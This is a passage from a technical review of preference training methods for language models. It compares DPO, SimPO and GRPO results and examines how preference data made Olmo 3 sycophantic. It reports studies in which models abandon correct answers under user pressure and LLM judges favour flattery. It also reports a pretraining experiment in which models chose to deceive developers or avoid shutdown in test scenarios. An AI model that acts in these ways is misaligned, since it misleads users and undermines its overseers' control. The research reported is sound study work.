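where $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens and $\gamma$ is the minimum margin. To reach that margin, the average log-probability per token must differ by $\gamma/\beta$ between the two responses. Li lists a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5. If SimPO used both, the required gap is 5, which would make each token of the chosen response typically about 148 times as likely as each token of the rejected one. When Geng and colleagues tuned SimPO for their small-model pairs, they tried ratios between 0.3 and 0.5.

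With that tuning, SimPO averaged 62.4 on 11 tests and DPO averaged 63.4. Excluding AlpacaEval reduces the gap from 1 point to 0.3.

Li also compared methods across model sizes, again on school maths problems:

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on new responses | 32.5 | 58.0 | not tested |

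The order reverses at 7B, where SimPO goes from last to first and leads SFT by 9.4 points. Much of this seems to be due to formatting, because the test accepts only answers in an exact format. With more lenient answer extraction, SFT scores 3.9 points higher (about 80.3) and SimPO 4.9 points lower (about 80.9), which cuts the lead to about 0.6 points.

The differences between methods also shrank on other tasks. At 1.5B parameters, five methods were 19.3 points apart on the school maths test but only 0.5 points apart on competition maths and on general reasoning tests. A new algorithm that does well on the training task may therefore make no difference on other tasks.

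Li found that a widely used tool for distributing data across GPUs ignored the seed, so runs with different seeds came out identical. It's worth checking that a new seed produces a different model before reporting how little scores vary across runs.

### Learning from fresh responses

PPO trains on responses the model generates during training, while ordinary DPO trains on a fixed set, so most comparisons of the two change both the training objective and whether the responses are newly generated.

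Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated them in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on its own responses and varied only how often the current model wrote a new batch. They compared these runs with GRPO, the relative of PPO used in Olmo 3's RLVR. GRPO can remove the need for a separate model to predict rewards (*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, 2025). Some runs trained on maths problems, with a program checking the answers, and others on real users' prompts, with a reward model choosing the best and worst responses. GPT-4o judged the two chat tests.

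| Training | New responses | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO | Before training only | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO | Every 100 steps | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO | Every step | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Using fresh responses made a much larger difference than the choice of algorithm. With fresh responses, the four maths results differ by less than the test's margin of error, and a different algorithm scores best on each chat test. Generating new responses every 100 steps was enough for maths, but the Arena-Hard results suggest that doing so more often may help with chat.

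In *Ultra-DPO*, a model trained with DPO on the fixed pairs in HH-RLHF kept getting better at telling chosen from rejected responses in held-out pairs, but its win rate against the starting model peaked and then fell. The pairs came from other models, so learning to rank them eventually stopped improving the model's own responses. A developer who stops training when accuracy on held-out pairs peaks will stop too late.

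Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, offers another explanation for why methods that repeatedly generate new responses succeed. These methods need a separate preference model to label the new responses, and Zhang found in controlled experiments that this model is a key factor. Zhang's method keeps the responses fixed but trains on the preference model's probabilities. If the preference model assigns only a 70% probability to the chosen response being better, the training target can reflect that uncertainty, whereas ordinary DPO treats every label as certain.

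The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because fresh responses always need something to label them. But Lanchantin and colleagues used the same program or reward model in every run, and the run with fixed responses still fell well behind. This suggests that freshness itself mattered, at least in their experiments.

For a developer who already uses DPO, this suggests an experiment that takes fewer resources than switching to PPO. They can pause training after 100 steps, have the current model answer the next batch of prompts, label those answers with their existing judge or reward model, and resume training. The fair baseline uses the same prompts, labeller and number of steps, but with every response generated before training begins.

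## Do recipes chosen for benchmark scores also produce aligned behaviour?

Recipes chosen for benchmark scores do not reliably produce aligned behaviour. An ablation can only find effects that its tests measure, and the average scores used to choose most recipes come mainly from tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The preference stage of Olmo 3 7B raised the model's benchmark scores but also more than doubled how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user objected. Almost none of the preference pairs show a model doing this, so reading them would not have exposed the problem. It is safer to test behaviour at every checkpoint and reject any recipe that breaks a set limit, however high its average score.

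### What an average leaves out

Some data comparisons, such as those by Djuhera and colleagues, included no safety test. Even when a behavioural test is included, averaging it with other scores can still hide a decline in behaviour. In a development version of the Olmo 3 model that answers directly, the best preference data raised the average of nine tests from 51.9 to 60.4. If a tenth test had measured how often the model keeps a correct answer after the user objects, that score would have fallen from 87.5 to 68.4, going by the rates that Blank and colleagues later measured on the released checkpoints. The average of all ten would still have risen, from 55.5 to 61.2.

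### How a model learned to back down

Blank and colleagues measured this behaviour, which they call sycophantic agreement, in two-turn conversations. The user asks a multiple-choice question from MMLU and the model answers. The user then makes one of 11 challenges, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model correct itself immediately. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changes to wrong ones.

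The study used 1,000 questions with each challenge, or 11,000 conversations per model. All 49 models could answer every question, so ignorance doesn't explain the changed answers.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Gives up a correct answer | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5% | 56.3% |
| After DPO | 31.6% | 57.5% |
| After RLVR | 33.0% | 58.0% |
| After DPO on LLM-judged pairs only | 21.1% | 57.2% |
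| After DPO on delta learning pairs only | 38.1% | 57.7% |

(The paper's text gives 35% for the last rate, but its detailed results give 38.1%.)

Each stage improved MMLU scores slightly. The released preference data had about 125,000 judged pairs, about 125,000 delta learning pairs, in which Qwen3 32B was always chosen over Qwen3 0.6B, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's effect, while the delta learning pairs alone produced more than the full dataset.

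By contrast, Tülu 3's 8B model, whose preference pairs were mostly LLM-judged, gave up correct answers less often after each stage of training, falling from 11.4% of the time after SFT to 7.0% after DPO and 5.3% after RLVR. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tülu 3 prompts but took the responses from the two Qwen3 models, the rate after DPO was 27.0%. MMLU accuracy was 58.5%, one percentage point higher than with the original data, so a developer choosing by MMLU would have picked the new pairs.

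The size of the effect depends on how the user objects. For the Olmo 3 model after DPO, the rate ranged from 0% to 92% across the 11 challenges. The researchers also tried six challenges that named a particular wrong answer, and the model gave in to these 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. Anyone who had used only those six would have concluded that DPO did no harm, because the rate was already close to 100% after SFT.

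The test is also artificial. The model had to reply with a single letter, so it couldn't defend its answer. Six of the 11 challenges order the model to try again, correct itself or acknowledge a mistake, so some of the rise may come from models following instructions more closely. All the trained models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

### What the two teachers pass on

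To find out where the behaviour came from, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models from the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint. They kept the delta learning prompts and changed the pair of teachers, meaning the models that write the chosen and rejected responses. They first measured how often each teacher gave up correct answers. Write $s_C$ for the rate of the chosen model and $s_R$ for that of the rejected one. Since DPO learns from the ratio between the two sources of responses, they used

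$$\ln\frac{s_C}{s_R}$$

to predict the rate of the trained model. It is positive when the chosen model gives in more often and negative when it gives in less often. The table shows five of the teacher pairs, with each teacher's own rate in brackets.

| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Log-ratio | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
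| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

The most surprising result is in the second row, where the student's rate of giving in rose from 12.5% to 28.0% even though both teachers gave in less often than the student did before training. This is another example of delta learning, but with an unwanted trait. The difference in firmness between two teachers can make a student less firm, even when both teachers are firmer than the student.

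SFT on only the chosen responses in the Olmo 3 preference data raised the rate to just 21.3%, so most of the effect depends on the contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Replacing DPO with another algorithm didn't help. Six alternatives, including SimPO, gave rates from about 32% to 45%.

Across the models, the log-ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in the student's rate ($R^2 = 0.76$). That figure depends heavily on Qwen3 0.6B, which supplies all the extreme ratios. Without the six teacher pairs that include it, $R^2$ falls to about 0.2. The log-ratio is therefore useful for flagging teacher pairs with very different rates, but poor for ranking pairs with similar rates. With Qwen3 14B chosen over Qwen3 4B, for example, the teachers' rates were 5.3% and 6.7%, so the log-ratio was slightly negative, but the student's rate still rose to 24.5%.

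### Why filtering failed

Blank and colleagues looked in several ways for a few thousand bad examples that might have caused the rise, but didn't find them. A developer could have removed such examples.

Only 4% of the pairs come from conversations with more than one user turn. The user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs, and in those, both responses do what the user asked and differ only in quality. The researchers also had a language model score how far each response in the whole dataset endorsed the user's view. Endorsement was slightly rarer among chosen responses (5.9%) than rejected ones (6.4%). When the user's premise was false and only one response accepted it, that response was chosen just 10.6% of the time. A careful reader would have concluded from these figures that the data teaches a model to correct its users.

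They also tried to trace the behaviour through the model's activations. They averaged the difference between the activations before and after DPO to get a direction for the change in behaviour, then removed the pairs whose chosen and rejected responses differed most in that direction. Removing 60,000 pairs this way had little effect on sycophantic agreement, although in earlier work removing 30,000 had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%.

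Training on random subsets of the delta learning pairs helps explain why:

| Delta learning pairs | Gives up a correct answer |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to match the full dataset of about 260,000. The signal seems to be spread thinly over all the pairs, so filtering down to 200,000 still leaves more than enough.

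The first rows show that running ablations on small samples to save compute can miss a large effect. With 10,000 pairs the rate rose by less than 2 points, which is easy to dismiss, but the same data at full size would nearly triple it.

Reading preference data is still useful for finding broken prompts and wrong labels, but a reader judges one pair at a time and can't see what 125,000 reasonable labels have in common. It makes more sense to question the teachers, which requires no training run, and then test the trained model.

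### How ordinary biases get through

Other biases are easier to see in the data. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find them without deciding in advance what to look for. They turn each response into a vector, take the difference between the two vectors in each pair, and train a small network to represent these differences with 32 features. About four features apply to any one pair. They use a language model to describe each feature in words, then a regression to estimate how much the feature changes a response's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

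| Dataset | Feature of a response | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |

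The penalty for refusing is consistent with the loss of safety that Ivison and colleagues saw after training on votes from the same site. It also conflicts with HH-RLHF, where annotators preferred refusals of such requests, so mixing the two datasets gives contradictory training signals. Movva and colleagues relabelled the Arena pairs in which the preference against refusals was harmful. This improved safety on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 37% without lowering overall performance. Targeted cleaning could work here because refusals can be identified by reading the paired responses.

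A reward model can exaggerate the preferences in its training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to be longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer while trying to keep everything else the same, then compared four reward models' choices with people's. When only one of two responses in the models' training data contained jargon, annotators had chosen that response 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time for jargon and for vagueness, and 39.4% of the time across all five features.

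The reward models chose lists even more often, 89.5% of the time, but people chose them nearly as often, so this preference is less clearly a fault. People chose the flattering response about 50% of the time and the reward models were close to that, but three LLM judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaces annotators with an LLM judge may therefore add a bias towards flattery that the annotators didn't have. These figures come from 100 questions per feature.

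Training can turn even a slight bias in the labels into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, showed when this happens. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim with probability $p$, and the reward model scores every agreeing response higher than every correcting one by the same amount $g$. With KL penalty $\beta$, the best model under the usual objective agrees with probability

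$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{g/\beta}}{p\,e^{g/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

If annotators prefer the agreeing response 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives $g = \ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2. A model that agreed with false claims 20% of the time would then do so 65% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 93% with $\beta = 0.05$. A model that agreed only 0.1% of the time would do so just 0.7% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$.

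Real rewards vary within each group, so whether the rate of agreement rises or falls depends on whether agreeing responses are overrepresented among the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tested. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of agreeing responses, just large enough to keep the rate of agreement from rising above the starting model's.

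This can't explain Olmo 3's sycophancy, at least in its simple form, because the chosen responses in its preference data didn't agree with users more often than the rejected ones. Preference data can apparently make a model sycophantic either because the labels favour agreement or because the teacher models that wrote the chosen and rejected responses differ in sycophancy, even if the responses never show it. An agreement penalty addresses the first cause but would have little effect on the second.

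Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with a penalty for long responses, using four seeds at each penalty strength. The responses got shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, while its MMLU score stayed the same. When the model was trained without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

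They also proved that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that has moved the bias elsewhere, because the new bias appears only in the trained model's own responses. The remedy is to track several traits in those responses. Of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough evidence to show that its correction had succeeded. Filtering pairs by length, as the Olmo 3 team did, raises the same concern, though a filter is gentler than a penalty on every token.

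### What pretraining leaves behind

Preference data may influence some behaviour less than the starting model does. In *Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues pretrained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI. One model saw ordinary web text, and one saw the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two saw ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

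The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. Some scenarios resembled situations described in the synthetic documents. They kept the others out of the documents to test whether the effect carried over to new situations.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
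|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, with data modelled on Olmo 3's. After this training, when asked in the system prompt to behave well, the model pretrained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining data included text about well-behaved AI.

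Post-training slightly raised the best model's rate of misaligned behaviour. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the post-training safety data, which covers dangerous requests and toxic text instead of deception or power-seeking. The model trained on text about misbehaving AI started out worse than the one trained on ordinary text but ended up better, perhaps because it had learned to recognize the behaviour that post-training then discouraged.

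The scenarios measure which option a small model picks in a written question, which may be weak evidence of what a capable model would do. The researchers ran each pretraining condition with one seed and didn't include RLVR in post-training. They describe the loss in capabilities as 2 to 4 points on the average of seven benchmarks, but the model that saw the good examples throughout dropped 11 points on each of two benchmarks, which test school science and everyday physical reasoning.

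Each pretraining run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, 250 times as many as an 8B DPO run for Tülu 3, so few developers could run this ablation. Adding one billion tokens at the end of pretraining, half of them synthetic, took less compute and worked nearly as well. After post-training, 15.2% of choices were misaligned, compared with 13.2% when the synthetic documents appeared throughout pretraining.

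A preference dataset that produces a safe result on one starting model may not do so on another, as Chang and colleagues' work on jailbreaks also suggests.

### Writing down the target first

Lambert says developers turn to preferences when a question has no right answer, such as which tone is kinder. Annotators then decide case by case what "better" means. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (September 2026), Sencar, Beka and colleagues instead wrote down principles before collecting any preference pairs.

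Their framework draws on Islamic ethics, theology and law. It asks for factual accuracy, separates matters of consensus from recognized disagreement, and lets a response decline to prescribe an answer where the tradition leaves room for choice. Seven experts spent about a year turning it into data:

1. An expert wrote a question, saw responses from three models side by side and rated each one great, acceptable or unacceptable.
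2. The team kept the question only if at least one response was unacceptable.
3. An expert wrote a good answer, or revised or approved an existing one, which became an SFT example.
4. The team paired good answers with the unacceptable ones to make preference pairs.

This produced 2,782 SFT examples and 5,386 preference pairs, and experts wrote the chosen response in 91% of the pairs. The researchers mixed these into a much larger general recipe for a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained one version without the new data, one with the SFT examples, and one with both the SFT examples and the preference pairs. The three senior experts then compared the versions on 150 new questions without knowing which was which.

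| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new data, against SFT examples | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| No new data, against both | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| SFT examples, against both | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The SFT examples clearly helped. The extra benefit from the preference pairs is not statistically significant, and on some questions the pairs seem to have made answers worse. They made up less than 3% of the 195,000 pairs used for DPO, so this is a weak test of what such pairs could do in larger numbers.

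The general benchmarks barely changed. Even the score on a test of Islamic knowledge only went from 74.2 to 74.0, although the experts saw a large difference. Improvements in behaviour, like losses, can fail to show up in a benchmark average.

The evaluation also has weaknesses. The judges were experts who had helped write the framework and supervised the data. Even with written principles to apply, they agreed on individual questions only slightly more than chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.14 overall and 0.04 for the last comparison, where 0 means chance and 1 means full agreement. The models with new data also wrote more than twice as many words, and longer answers tended to win, though the framework does call for context and explanation.

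### Choosing a recipe by its behaviour

The most direct remedy is to run behavioural tests after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR, so developers can see which stage caused a change. The sycophancy test needs 11,000 very short conversations, which take little compute compared with a training run. It should use several kinds of pressure because the results can differ between them. When Blank and colleagues replaced the Tülu 3 responses with Qwen3 ones, the sycophancy rate was 20 points higher than with the original data on ordinary challenges but 1.5 points lower on challenges that named a wrong answer. The tests should also measure confidence, length and refusals, since fixing one trait can shift another.

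Setting a limit for each behaviour prevents a gain in maths from offsetting a loss in honesty. The developer might discard any recipe whose model abandons more than 15% of its correct answers when challenged or refuses too few harmful requests, then choose the recipe with the best average score from the rest. On 1,000 independent questions, a measured rate of 14% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so a recipe just under the limit needs a repeat run. The evidence for limits is indirect. Limits would have caught the damage from the Chatbot Arena votes and the change in Olmo 3, but none of these studies compared models chosen with limits to models chosen by average alone. The developer should also reserve some challenges for a final check.

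Preference data from varied teachers looks safer than data from a fixed pair. LLM-judged pairs from many models raised Olmo 3's sycophancy rate to 21.1%, compared with 38.1% for the fixed pair. The rate still rose, possibly because stronger models win more comparisons and also tend to be more sycophantic. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, which may mean giving up some of the gain in maths that Olmo 3 got from its lopsided Qwen3 pairs. Reversing the labels is no solution, because the resulting model had a sycophancy rate of 0.6% but scored only 39.3% on MMLU, partly because it often failed to give a clear answer.

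Later training can sometimes repair what an earlier stage damaged, so each stage may not have to be perfect. Post-training reduced misaligned choices in the worst models from Tice and colleagues' experiment, and Tülu 3's sycophancy fell a little further during RLVR. But Olmo 3's sycophancy persisted through RLVR, going from 31.6% to 33.0%. That is unsurprising if the final stage rewards correct answers without ever having a user dispute them, since the model then gets no training in keeping a correct answer when challenged. Training on conversations in which users object, with a reward for keeping correct answers and changing wrong ones, might fix this. Blank and colleagues didn't test such a stage, and a developer who did would need to check that the model still accepts valid corrections.
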